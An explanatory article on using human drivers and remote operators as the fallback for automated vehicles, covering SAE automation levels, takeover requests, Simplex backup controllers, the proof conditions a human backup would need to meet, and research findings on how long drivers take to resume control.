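# Human drivers and operators as the fallback for automated systems

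## What does it mean to use a person as the fallback?

A human fallback is a person who takes control of an automated system when it reaches a situation it cannot handle. A car that drives itself on the motorway has one in the driver's seat, an airliner on autopilot has two in the cockpit, and some vehicles with nobody on board have one working remotely. This lets engineers put a system into service before it can handle every situation, but safety then depends on whether the person responds, how soon, and what they do.

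### One handover, step by step

A car is travelling at 90 km/h on a motorway with conditional automation switched on. The system does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. The driver is answering messages on a phone. Researchers use the term "non-driving task" for this and anything else a driver does instead of driving while the automation is in control. A broken-down lorry blocks the lane ahead, and the system cannot perform the manoeuvre needed to get past it.

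The system detects the obstruction and issues a takeover request, the signal that the driver must resume control. It may be a chime, a dashboard message or a vibration in the seat. UNECE, the UN commission responsible for many of the world's vehicle rules, calls this signal a transition demand. Under its regulation on automated lane keeping, the car's built-in displays must stop whatever else the driver was using them for when the signal is issued, but this doesn't affect the phone, which stays on.

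The time budget and the takeover time both start at the takeover request. The time budget ends when the system reaches its limit or the car reaches the hazard. The takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, a request 250 metres before the lorry gives the driver ten seconds. If the driver takes four seconds to look up, put the phone down, work out what the warning is about, check the mirror and turn the wheel, six seconds and 150 metres of road remain for getting round the lorry. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of takeover research, describes systems that also slow the car while they wait, and this lengthens the time budget a little.

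The international standard ISO 21959 says takeover time ends when manual driving starts, but Liang and colleagues found that researchers interpret this in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button to switch to manual. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually a steering angle above two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way down. Liang and colleagues chose the conscious input, partly because reaching for the wheel is closer to a reflex. The choice matters a good deal for safety, because a driver whose hands are on the wheel may not yet have done anything to avoid a hazard. When the automation fails without issuing a request, researchers have to start timing at the critical event instead of at the request.

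A driver can also take over within the time budget and still crash, for instance by swerving into a car in the next lane. Researchers therefore separately measure takeover quality, which is how safely the person drives after resuming control. They judge it by lane keeping, harsh steering or pedal use, distance to hazards and crashes.

If the driver does nothing, many systems automatically carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. The manoeuvre is also meant for cases where the system fails badly. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European project's taxonomy of automated driving terms, defines "fallback" as either a person's response in taking over the driving or the system's own response in reaching a minimal risk condition. The stop is a poorer outcome than a good takeover, because a stationary car on a motorway blocks the lane for everyone behind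 it.

A blocked lane is a fairly simple situation to take over in. In a more complicated example from the standards body SAE International, reproduced in FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), a system driving in congested motorway traffic meets emergency responders who are sending everyone to the exit after a serious crash. Before steering and braking, the person in the driver's seat has to understand a scene they have not been watching.

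### Who watches the road, and who acts?

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels that matter for a human fallback are 2, 3 and 4. Two questions are enough to tell them apart, and each had a column in SAE's early summary table, *Automated driving*.

| Level | Who watches the road? | Who acts when the system cannot? |
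|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, throughout | The driver, with or without a warning |
| 3, conditional automation | The system | The fallback user, when the system issues a request |
| 4, high automation | The system | The system |

At Level 2 the driver's duty hardly changes, even though the car steers and controls its speed and can seem to be driving itself. The UN rules on driver control assistance, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, describe such systems as supporting the driver without replacing them. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from the driving task.

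The car does all the driving at both Level 3 and Level 4, but the levels differ in what they assume about the human. In the older SAE wording, quoted in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, a Level 3 system drives "with the expectation that the human driver will respond appropriately" to a request, while a Level 4 system drives "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately". The current standard keeps this distinction. According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), where DDT stands for "dynamic driving task", Level 3 operation assumes that a person is available, and Levels 4 and 5 do not. The UN technical rules of June 2026 also separate features that need a fallback user from features that do not, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT.

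SAE defines its automation levels by the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what that party actually does. SAE's example is a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and ignores the road. That person still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. By the same logic, the label "Level 3" means that a manufacturer expects someone to take over, but it isn't evidence that anyone can.

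The automation level applies to the feature in use, not the whole car. One car may offer a Level 3 feature on the motorway and a Level 2 feature elsewhere, so the same person may be free to look away from the road at one moment and have to watch it the next.

### Supervisor, fallback user, remote operator

People stand behind automated systems in three different roles, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to the others.

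A supervisor watches automation that is working and must notice trouble unaided. The Level 2 driver is the everyday example. The hardest event to handle is a silent failure, an automation error that comes with no warning. Psychologists describe two difficulties of the job. One is the vigilance decrement, which means that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. The other is being out of the loop, which means no longer following what the automation is doing well enough to step in promptly and correctly.

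A fallback user, such as a driver using a phone, does not have to keep watch because the system alerts them when they need to take over. The British standards body BSI, in *Fallback user* (2023), describes someone who can intervene "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving related activities". That is sensible, since a driver who is reading needs less time than one who has climbed into the back seat, but BSI does not specify the number of seconds. SAE's definition, as FAME gives it, requires the fallback user to respond both to takeover requests and to evident vehicle failures that affect driving. A burst tyre would presumably count, even if the system gave no alert.

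A remote operator is somewhere else, and the vehicle or the company running it makes contact over a network. Several jobs go under this name, and the glossary *Automated Driving Roles* separates them:

- A remote driver performs at least part of the driving.
- A remote fallback-ready user takes over when the system cannot continue.
- A remote assistant gives information or advice to a system that goes on driving.
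- A remote monitor observes.

Only people who take control of the vehicle's motion are its fallback in the full sense. A vehicle waiting for an assistant's advice still has to keep itself safe. Legal frameworks define these roles differently, so a job title alone seldom shows what the person can do.

The roles can also blur without anyone intending it. If a Level 3 system fails to recognise its own limit, it doesn't ask the fallback user to take over. The user then has to notice the problem unprompted, as a supervisor would, even though Level 3 allowed them to spend the last ten minutes on something else.

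### A trusted backup and what it buys

When a controller works well but is too complex to verify, such as a large neural network, the standard approach in control engineering is to let it run the system and add a simpler controller as a backup. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which has four parts. The main controller normally operates the system, a monitor tracks the system's state, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the steering and brakes. The fourth part, the backup policy, takes over when the main controller may no longer keep the system safe, and engineers make it simple enough to trust.

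The monitor computes where the main controller's next command would take the car and checks whether the backup policy could still bring the car to safety from there. If it could, the switch lets the command through; otherwise, the switch immediately hands control to the backup policy. The backup policy can still bring the car to safety because the car is at a point that passed the same check one step earlier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) compares the idea to always keeping a "Plan B".

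A backup controller can prevent a crash only if it takes over in time. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can keep from crashing. Suppose the backup policy is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. A car approaching the wall at 20 metres a second needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop, so the switch must happen before the gap falls to 40 metres. It could happen much earlier, but a car that ran on its backup policy all the time would be safe but of little use. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) makes this point, drawing on earlier work on Simplex. The difficulty is giving the main controller as much freedom as possible while still switching in time.

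A backup shortens the proof horizon, the length of future time over which engineers must show that the system is safe. They need to show that braking works from wherever the switch to the backup may happen, and that it ends in a state where the car can stay safely, such as standing still out of the way of traffic. Without a backup, they would have to show that the neural network stays safe for as long as it drives, in every situation it may meet. A proof about four seconds of braking can therefore replace a proof about the whole journey. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. It does depend on an accurate model of the car and a monitor that catches every dangerous case, and the backup policy has to meet strict formal conditions.

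Hobbs and colleagues open with a case in which, in Simplex terms, the pilot was the main controller and the machine was the backup. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, an automatic ground collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

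Hobbs and colleagues describe this pattern more generally. They name a human pilot as one possible main controller, alongside neural networks and other complex software. They also allow for a human supervisor, who may switch the protection off, change its sensitivity or trigger the recovery by hand, and an operator, who may return control to the main controller once the danger has passed. They do not describe the person as the trusted backup. Conditional automation reverses the F-16's arrangement by having the complex software drive and the human serve as the backup.

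Musau and colleagues use a human as an analogy for the backup in Simplex. They compare the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can intervene. The analogy explains the design well, but it makes the human fallback look better than it is. An instructor watches the road for the whole lesson, expects the student to make mistakes, and has a foot near the brake, whereas the driver with the phone may lawfully be doing none of this when the chime sounds.

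Still, using the driver as the fallback has an obvious appeal. If engineers could rely on the driver as they rely on the braking program, they would have to prove the system safe only for the seconds until the handover, and the driver would handle everything after that. Can a person be relied on in that way?

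## What would a person have to guarantee for the proof to stop at the handover?

When the backup is a braking program, engineers prove that the system switches to it early enough and that braking works from that point. When the backup is a driver, they can still prove that the takeover request comes early enough, but nobody can prove that the driver will then drive safely, so engineers have to assume it.

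### The conditions on a backup

Any backup has to be available within a known time and keep the system safe starting from any state in which it may receive control. The braking program described earlier meets both conditions, since it responds almost at once and the switch hands it control while there is still enough room to stop.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) formally states the safety condition for a car that pairs machine-learning software with a simpler safety layer. There must be a set of states from which the safety layer can always find an action that it can verify as safe and that keeps the car in the set at the next step. If the car starts in the set, the safety layer can therefore keep it there indefinitely. Mathematicians call such a set invariant. The state of the speeding car two feet from a wall is outside it.

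When the backup is a machine, engineers can often compute the region where it works. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, did this for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path along a pavement. They calculated how far the robot could stray from the path when it started from different positions. Their monitor then checks whether each command from the main controller would keep the robot inside the computed region one step later.

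With a person as the backup, let T be the takeover time, τ the time budget, and R the set of states from which the person can recover. The proof can stop at the handover if all of the following hold:

- The person always takes over within the time budget, so T ≤ τ.
- The person keeps the car safe from every state in R.
- The automation keeps the car safe throughout τ.
- The car is in R whenever the person takes over.

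The region R is much harder to establish for a driver than for a robot. It depends on the driver as well as the car, because a 60-metre gap may be enough for someone who has been watching the road but too little for someone who has just looked up. The car also has to be in R whenever the driver acts, which may be one second after the request or nine. This applies even if the driver grabs the wheel at the chime before working out what is wrong, because that driver has also received control.

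Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, explains why a car cannot easily tell whether its driver is ready. Looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car are separate things that develop at different rates. In Feng's example, a car approaching roadworks asks the driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready", but may have understood the scene or may only have done as asked. A camera can record the glance, but the driver's ability to recover depends on what they have understood.

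### How far the proof still has to reach

*Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) builds similar conditions into an algorithm that designs controllers automatically. It starts from a US regulator's description of cars that drive themselves but whose driver is expected to be available for occasional control. The paper divides time into steps and gives the driver a fixed number of them to respond. The system must alert the driver at least that many steps before any unsafe state, and the automation must drive correctly in the meantime.

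Their algorithm is for cases where no fully automatic controller can guarantee the requirements against everything other road users might do. It computes how those road users could force a failure, then looks for the moves that would have to be ruled out for the automation to stay safe. The automation can't prevent another car from making these moves, but it can watch for them and call the driver when one occurs. The algorithm selects moves that come early enough before a possible failure to give the driver time to respond.

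Li and colleagues demonstrate this with a car that has to follow a second car and keep it in sight, while a third may cut in and block both its view and its path. From the starting position, the algorithm found three combinations of moves by the other two cars that should trigger a request. The driver's response time in this demonstration was one step.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm produces either a fully automatic controller or one that warns the driver in time and stays safe while it waits, but they prove nothing about the driving that follows. The human in their model can be "any arbitrary relation" between what the driver observes and does, including someone who steers straight into a barrier. The designer also supplies the response time. Li and colleagues mention reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, citing a 1982 work on how quickly drivers respond to things on the road,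 but a driver who is answering messages has to stop doing that first.

A perfectly reliable driver shortens the period the proof must cover but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the monitor checks the situation every Δ seconds and the driver has a time budget of τ seconds. A problem that becomes detectable just after one check has to wait for the next, and the driver may then use the whole time budget. At each check, engineers therefore need to know that the automation will stay safe for Δ + τ seconds. With checks every tenth of a second and a time budget of ten seconds, the proof horizon is 10.1 seconds. That's far shorter than a journey, but it includes the seconds in which the car is approaching something it cannot handle.

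The monitor also has to detect the problem ten seconds ahead, whereas Jäger and colleagues' monitor has to detect it only one step ahead because its backup responds immediately. Some dangers appear with much less warning. If a ladder falls off a van 40 metres ahead, no takeover request can give the driver ten seconds, so the automation has to handle it alone. Li and colleagues exclude the equivalent problem at the start of a drive by assuming that every dangerous state is at least the driver's response time away.

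Proposals for advanced AI with mathematical safety guarantees also include a backup. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends one family of these proposals, suggests monitoring whether new observations fit the mathematical model on which the guarantee rests. If they don't, the AI system would shut down or hand over to a trustworthy backup. The paper also suggests adjusting how far ahead the verification reaches.

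A slow backup would be a problem if the alarm means that the model no longer fits the world, because a proof based on that model can't show that the main system will stay safe for the next ten seconds. The same is true when a car alerts its driver because of a situation its designers did not foresee. A proof can more easily cover a planned handover at a motorway exit, since the model includes that situation and the car can give plenty of notice.

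### What the waiting costs

With a time budget of seven seconds, a car at 100 km/h covers 194 metres, and with ten seconds at 130 km/h it covers 361 metres. The automation has to keep the car safe over that whole distance, or over a shorter one if it slows down while it waits for the driver.

Other traffic becomes harder to predict over the same period. If a nearby car may brake or accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared, then after t seconds it could be up to ½ × 3 × t² metres ahead of or behind where it would be at a constant speed. Doubling the wait therefore quadruples this uncertainty.

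| Time since the request | Distance at 100 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h | Uncertainty in the other car's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 28 m | 36 m | 1.5 m either way |
| 3 seconds | 83 m | 108 m | 13.5 m either way |
| 7 seconds | 194 m | 253 m | 73.5 m either way |
| 10 seconds | 278 m | 361 m | 150 m either way |

The last column doesn't account for speed limits or for a braking car eventually stopping. A car that accelerated at this rate for seven seconds would go from 100 to about 176 km/h. If it levelled off at 130 km/h, it would gain only 47 metres. The braking figure stays at 73.5 metres, because a car braking from 100 km/h at this rate is still moving after seven seconds.

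If an automated car holds its speed 60 metres behind another car travelling equally fast, it is easy to prove that the two cannot collide within the next second. Even if the car in front brakes, the gap can shrink by only 1.5 metres. The proof fails over seven seconds, because the gap could then shrink by 73.5 metres, which is more than the original 60.

Real automation would brake when the car in front did, so a proof is still possible despite the uncertainty. But engineers have to show that the automation has a safe response to everything the surrounding cars might do during the wait, including cars in the next lane if it may need to move there. A braking program that takes over within a tenth of a second avoids most of this wait, but engineers still have to prove that its braking is safe.

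### When the takeover time has no upper limit

Some drivers will be asleep when the takeover request comes, and a few will be ill. No time budget is long enough for every driver, so engineers can't be certain that the takeover time T will be within the budget τ. They can still try to limit the probability of failure.

A handover fails only if the driver takes over too late, the driver takes over in time but loses control, or the automation fails while it is waiting. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of three terms:

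P(failure per handover) ≤ P(T > τ) + P(loss of control, given T ≤ τ) + P(automation fails during τ)

This holds even if the three problems tend to occur together. It is somewhat pessimistic because it counts every late takeover as a failure, although a minimal risk manoeuvre may still keep the car safe. If engineers could show that the manoeuvre fails in at most one late takeover in 50, they could divide the first term by 50.

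As an invented example, suppose that one driver in 1,000 responds too late, that two in 1,000 of those who respond in time lose control, and that the automation fails during one wait in 10,000. The bound is then 0.0031, or about three failures per 1,000 handovers. Halving the number of late responses would lower the bound only to 0.0026, because most of the risk in this example comes from drivers losing control after they take over.

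Multiplying the bound by the number of handovers per hour gives the maximum failure rate per hour. With one handover every ten hours, 0.0031 per handover becomes 0.00031 per hour, or at most one failure in about 3,200 hours on average. With two handovers an hour, it is one in about 160 hours. A less reliable driver can therefore meet the same hourly limit if handovers are rare, although drivers who seldom have to take over may become worse at it.

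For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's standard for an "extremely improbable" failure, a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. If a system handed over control once every ten hours, fewer than one handover in 100 million could fail under that standard. Regulators do not hold cars to the aviation standard, but the calculation shows how reliable a backup may need to be for a proof to depend on it.

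A longer time budget reduces the number of late takeovers, but the automation then has to stay safe for longer. The longer budget may also lead to more handovers, because the monitor has to call the driver on weaker evidence and many situations that might become dangerous in ten seconds will resolve themselves.

Li and colleagues include this trade-off in their algorithm. It treats a state far from any failure as less likely to lead to one, because other road users would have to make several bad moves in a row. However, handing over at that point leaves the driver in control for longer. They also note that frequent handovers require the driver to pay constant attention, which defeats the purpose of the automation.

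Choosing τ well requires knowing how the slowest drivers behave, because an average takeover time does not determine how many people miss the deadline.

### Why nobody can check a driver in advance

Engineers do not always have to verify a backup before they use it. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check an unverified backup while the system is running. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical machines.)

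At each step, the main controller proposes its next command. The backup controller adds a plan for reaching safety after that command, such as steering to the side of the road and stopping. A decision module computes where the combined plan would take the system. It accepts the combined plan only if the system would stay safe throughout and could keep repeating the last command forever without danger.

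If the plan passes, the module stores it and lets the main controller's command through. If it fails, the module discards it and continues with the last plan that passed. As long as the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one stored, because the module never replaces a safe plan with an unsafe one. Both controllers can therefore make mistakes without endangering the system.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this in simulations of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone guided three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart, more than the required 1,500. The module also kept 15 aircraft just over 1,500 feet apart.

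This method can't be used with a driver, because the decision module needs the backup's commands in advance. The F-16 simulation could run the neural networks forward repeatedly to compute their commands, but nobody can run a copy of the driver. The driver answering messages hasn't decided how to steer round the broken-down lorry, and may not know it is there.

A program could try to allow for everything the driver might do. Mehmood and colleagues handle smaller uncertainties this way, by computing every state the system could reach. In a simulation of seven robots, uncertainty about their speeds made the set of possible positions grow over time, because a fixed plan does not correct for errors. For a driver, the possibilities would include swerving into the next lane, so hardly any plan on a busy motorway would pass. A decision module that rejects every new plan is still safe by their definition,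 as Mehmood and colleagues point out, but it makes the main controller useless.

They do suggest one way for a person to help. A group of fast-moving aircraft could fly in circles that do not cross, which would "allow time for human intervention". If the aircraft could circle safely indefinitely, the person could take as long as they needed. A car moving in a motorway lane has no similar way to wait. It would have to stop clear of traffic, and if it can do that reliably by itself, the proof no longer depends on the driver.

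In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) also use a machine as the fallback. Their monitor predicts the effects of a command several steps ahead in a driving simulator. If it finds a problem, it rejects the command, and a simpler controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

### Putting a model of the person into the proof

Even if nobody can compute what a person will do, engineers may be able to estimate how likely each action is. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) tried this with a simulated surveillance drone in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*. The drone mostly flies itself, while a remote operator steers its camera, decides whether it should circle a target again for a better picture, and chooses its route at some points.

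They modeled the operator as a random process. Workload is low or high with equal probability, and high workload reduces the chance of a good picture. A more proficient operator starts with a better chance, and fatigue reduces it after a certain number of tasks. They combined this with a model of the drone to form a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. A computer then searched for the best flight plan.

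Their results show how much a plan can depend on the operator. One simulated operator always avoided danger zones, and the best plan for that operator used eight units of fuel. Another was more willing to enter them, and the best plan for that operator used five units but took the drone through a danger zone.

Feng and colleagues invented the probabilities in the model because they had no data on real operators. They chose numbers that matched general trends in earlier research and aimed only to demonstrate the method. They can guarantee only that a plan performs as calculated if the operator behaves like the model.

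They then weakened this assumption by treating the mission as a game in which the operator may make any choice, including the worst one. Such an operator could send the drone round in a loop forever, so they assumed that the operator sometimes leaves the choice of route to the drone. When the operator never did so, a mission took about 3,500 time units in the worst case, compared with about 400 in one version with fixed probabilities.

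Between these extremes, they propose limiting the operator to a range of plausible behaviour. A wider range makes the plan more robust but slower, and the guarantee still depends on the operator staying within that range. Their model also leaves out how long the operator takes to respond. They list this as future work, but it would be one of the first things to include for a car's fallback.

Other projects model the person in more detail or learn the model from data:

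- *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) describes a method for switching control between an operator and an automatic controller. It uses separate models of how each controls the system, together with a model of the operator's mental state.
- *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) reports experiments with a simulated wheelchair and drone. The researchers recorded a person's commands and used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour, to build the model.
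- *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) applies a learned driver model to car-following. The resulting controller can give the driver advice or override the driver's acceleration, and its guarantee covers "all admissible human and environmental behaviours".

Basing the driver model on data is better than inventing numbers, but the guarantee covers only "admissible" behavior, meaning behavior the model includes. A model learned from a few hundred ordinary takeovers would probably contain very little about the one driver in 10,000 who does something bizarre, and a strict safety proof has to account for that driver.

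### The case for a human backup

A person may still be a good backup in practice. A proof depends on an accurate model, but people can often handle situations that the model leaves out. For example, a driver who sees a police officer waving traffic towards an exit can usually work out what to do, even if the specification doesn't cover the officer's gestures.

Researchers who build these systems rely on people to handle situations that the designers did not foresee. Feng and colleagues wanted operators to be able to redirect the drone in such situations. Li and colleagues let the driver take control at any time, and they consider it unsafe for the automation to override the driver because the environment is hard to model fully. A person can therefore make a car safer without shortening its proof. If engineers have shown that the car can always stop safely by itself, the proof holds even if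 the driver is asleep, and a driver who sometimes prevents an unnecessary stop is a benefit.

People may also make different mistakes from machines. Suppose the automation mishandles one situation in 1,000 and a driver mishandles one in 100. If their errors are independent, both will fail in only one situation in 100,000. Two copies of the same software would do much worse because they would tend to fail together. Bansal and colleagues give this reason for combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, and a human differs from a neural network more than almost any other backup would.

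But a driver who works differently from the automation may still not fail independently of it. Suppose one situation in ten occurs in fog and all the errors happen there. For the overall error rates to stay the same, the automation would have to fail in 1% of foggy situations and the driver in 10%. Even if their errors within the fog are unrelated, both would then fail in one situation in 10,000 overall, ten times as often as before. Low sun and confusing roadworks could have a similar effect, and a car is likely to hand over to the driver in these kinds of conditions.

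The driver also depends on the automation to request a takeover. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent only if neither passes information to the other, directly or through other functions, because faults can travel along the same route. By that definition, a driver who waits for the automation's alert is not independent of it. If the automation mistakes a lorry for open road, it may neither brake nor alert the driver.

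The person and the machine can also cause an accident together. Feng and colleagues describe how the operator of a Global Hawk, a large military drone, commanded it to taxi at 6 knots. Its automated mission-planning software accelerated it to 155 knots, and it ran off the runway and crashed. They blame poor coordination between the operator and the automation. Multiplying the operator's error rate by the automation's would not account for this kind of failure.

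## How long do drivers take to resume control?

Across many experiments, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request or a critical event. The averages for particular conditions ranged from under one second to almost twenty. Much of this variation comes from what the drivers were doing, how much time the experimenters gave them, and which action counted as a response.

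### From the request to the first input

A driver has to perceive the request to take over, look at the road, work out what is wrong, move hands and feet to the controls, choose a response and carry it out. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues describe a similar sequence in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019).

*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) surveys earlier experiments, including one in which drivers were reading a magazine when they were asked to take over. They looked back at the road after 1.3 to 1.4 seconds on average, but took 5.66 to 7.84 seconds to get their hands on the wheel. They had little reason to rush, because there was no traffic and the situation was not critical.

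Zhang and colleagues report that, in another experiment by members of their team, drivers spent more time moving their arms from the task to the controls than perceiving and processing the takeover request, especially when they had far to reach. A driver holding a phone also has to put it down.

In real traffic, drivers do not always follow the steps in the same order. Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023), in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, gave 30 drivers four requests each on public roads. For 38% of the requests, the driver was already looking at the road ahead. But for 72%, wherever the driver had been looking, they first glanced at the instrument cluster behind the steering wheel, and only then took hold of the wheel, put a foot on the accelerator and switched the automation off.

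The steps can also overlap. A driver can have both hands on the wheel while still reading the warning. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza warn in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (2024) that drivers may take control before they are aware of a threat. A takeover time therefore shows when a driver acted, but is only indirect evidence of what the driver had understood by then.

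### Which action stops the clock?

The measured time depends heavily on which action ends the measurement. The drivers reading magazines took 1.4 seconds to look back at the road and 7.84 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. A paper could report either time as the driver's "reaction time", but a car at 90 km/h travels 35 metres in the first and 196 metres in the second.

Many researchers stop timing when the driver has turned the steering wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal through 10% of its travel, as Gold and colleagues did in 2013. Others use the steering wheel's acceleration or the first input of any kind. The choice can affect which influences an experiment detects. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios. An experimenter who stopped timing when drivers were physically ready might conclude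 that a difficult scenario causes no delay, even if drivers then hesitated before steering.

The two-degree and 10% thresholds also leave out the accelerator. Favaro and colleagues tested 40 people in a simulator, recording steering, brake and accelerator inputs separately, and found that 78% responded by accelerating and steering rather than braking. If the researchers had recorded only steering and braking, they could have missed when some of these drivers first responded.

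Studies use the term "takeover time" for different measures. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), a study of two real cars, uses it for the interval between the driver taking over and the collision. The study uses "takeover reaction time" for what other researchers call takeover time.

Measuring response time also requires a clear starting point. Zhang and colleagues left out experiments in which the hazard and the takeover request appeared at different moments. In one, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request, so nobody could tell which of the two they were responding to.

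### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues found a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds across 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies, nearly all published from 2015 to 2018, covered partial automation and above, and each measured the time until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The overall mean was calculated from 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The researchers gave an experiment with 20 participants as much weight as one with over 100, so that a few large studies would not dominate.

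The meta-analysis estimated the effect of each condition by comparing pairs of conditions from the same experiment. For example, if drivers in one simulator took over with and without a phone in their hands, the difference between the two average takeover times estimated the effect of the phone, since the car, the road and the takeover request were the same. The meta-analysis then averaged these differences across studies.

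| Change in condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| A device held in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and no other task | +1.19 s |
| Surrounding traffic | +0.49 s |
| A visual task without a handheld device, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
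| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. Watching a film on a mounted screen delays the driver's response by only about 0.3 seconds, while holding a device delays it by over a second. Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers should not use handheld devices if they may have to take over urgently.

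The effect of practice makes it hard to apply the overall average to ordinary driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the measured takeovers were not the driver's first. Experimenters had also usually introduced the system and the task shortly beforehand. A driver who has not taken over for three months may take closer to the first-time figure, or longer.

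Age made no consistent difference in how quickly drivers resumed control, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reflexes by taking over promptly out of caution, and they may also become less absorbed in other tasks.

### Predicting one takeover

The conditions in these experiments tend to occur together. Researchers who study Level 3, for example, usually give drivers both a task and a longer time budget. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, with a term for differences between studies.

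The model adds up effects on the logarithm of takeover time, which is the same as multiplying the time by a factor for each condition. It starts at 2.89 seconds for a Level 2 driver with no visual task, no traffic to consider and no urgency, who gets neither a sound nor a vibration. The main factors are:

- 1.33 for Level 3 or above
- 0.81 for an audible request
- 1.10 for a visual task
- 1.26 for a handheld device
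- 1.20 for other road users whom the driver has to take into account
- 0.80 for medium urgency, such as a time budget of 8 to 15 seconds
- 0.63 for high urgency, such as a time budget of 8 seconds or less

For a Level 3 driver who is watching a mounted screen when a chime sounds in an urgent situation with no other traffic, the predicted time to resume control is 2.89 × 1.33 × 0.81 × 1.10 × 0.63, or about 2.15 seconds. The prediction rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding the screen, 3.43 seconds if the screen is mounted but the situation is not urgent, and 4.32 seconds if the driver is holding the screen and the situation is not urgent.

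Because the effects multiply, the device adds 0.56 seconds in urgent situations and 0.89 seconds in others. Both are less than the 1.33 seconds from the paired experiments, so the estimated effect depends on the method as well as the situation.

The driver answering messages behind the broken-down lorry had ten seconds to take over, a phone in hand and other cars to watch for. The model predicts that drivers in this situation take 4.2 seconds on average to resume control, close to the four seconds assumed in the example. An individual driver could be much faster or slower.

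### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

A longer time budget delays drivers by more than a second. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction that the traffic psychologist Heikki Summala drew for braking, between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they want to. With time to spare, drivers check the mirrors, adjust their seating position and assess the traffic before they touch the controls. In one experiment, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average, but this doesn't mean they needed that long.

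Part of the effect may also come from how researchers calculate the average. They leave out drivers who have not responded by the time the car reaches the obstacle, because those drivers have no takeover time. Suppose four drivers would respond after 2, 3, 4 and 8 seconds. With a five-second budget, only the first three count, and their average is 3 seconds. With a ten-second budget, all four count, and the average rises to 4.25 seconds even though each driver's response time is the same.

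Liang and colleagues list experiments that tested several time budgets. Six of them reported an average takeover time for each:

| Speed | Time budgets tested | Average takeover times, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 5 and 7 s | 2.10 and 2.89 s |
| 110 km/h | 4 and 8 s | 2.28 and 2.80 s |
| 97 km/h | 4 and 7 s | 1.75 and 1.79 s |
| 72 km/h | 4.5 and 7.5 s | 2.07 and 1.91 s |
| 64 km/h | 5, 8 and 10 s | 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 s |
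| 60 km/h | 3, 7, 11 and 15 s | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s |

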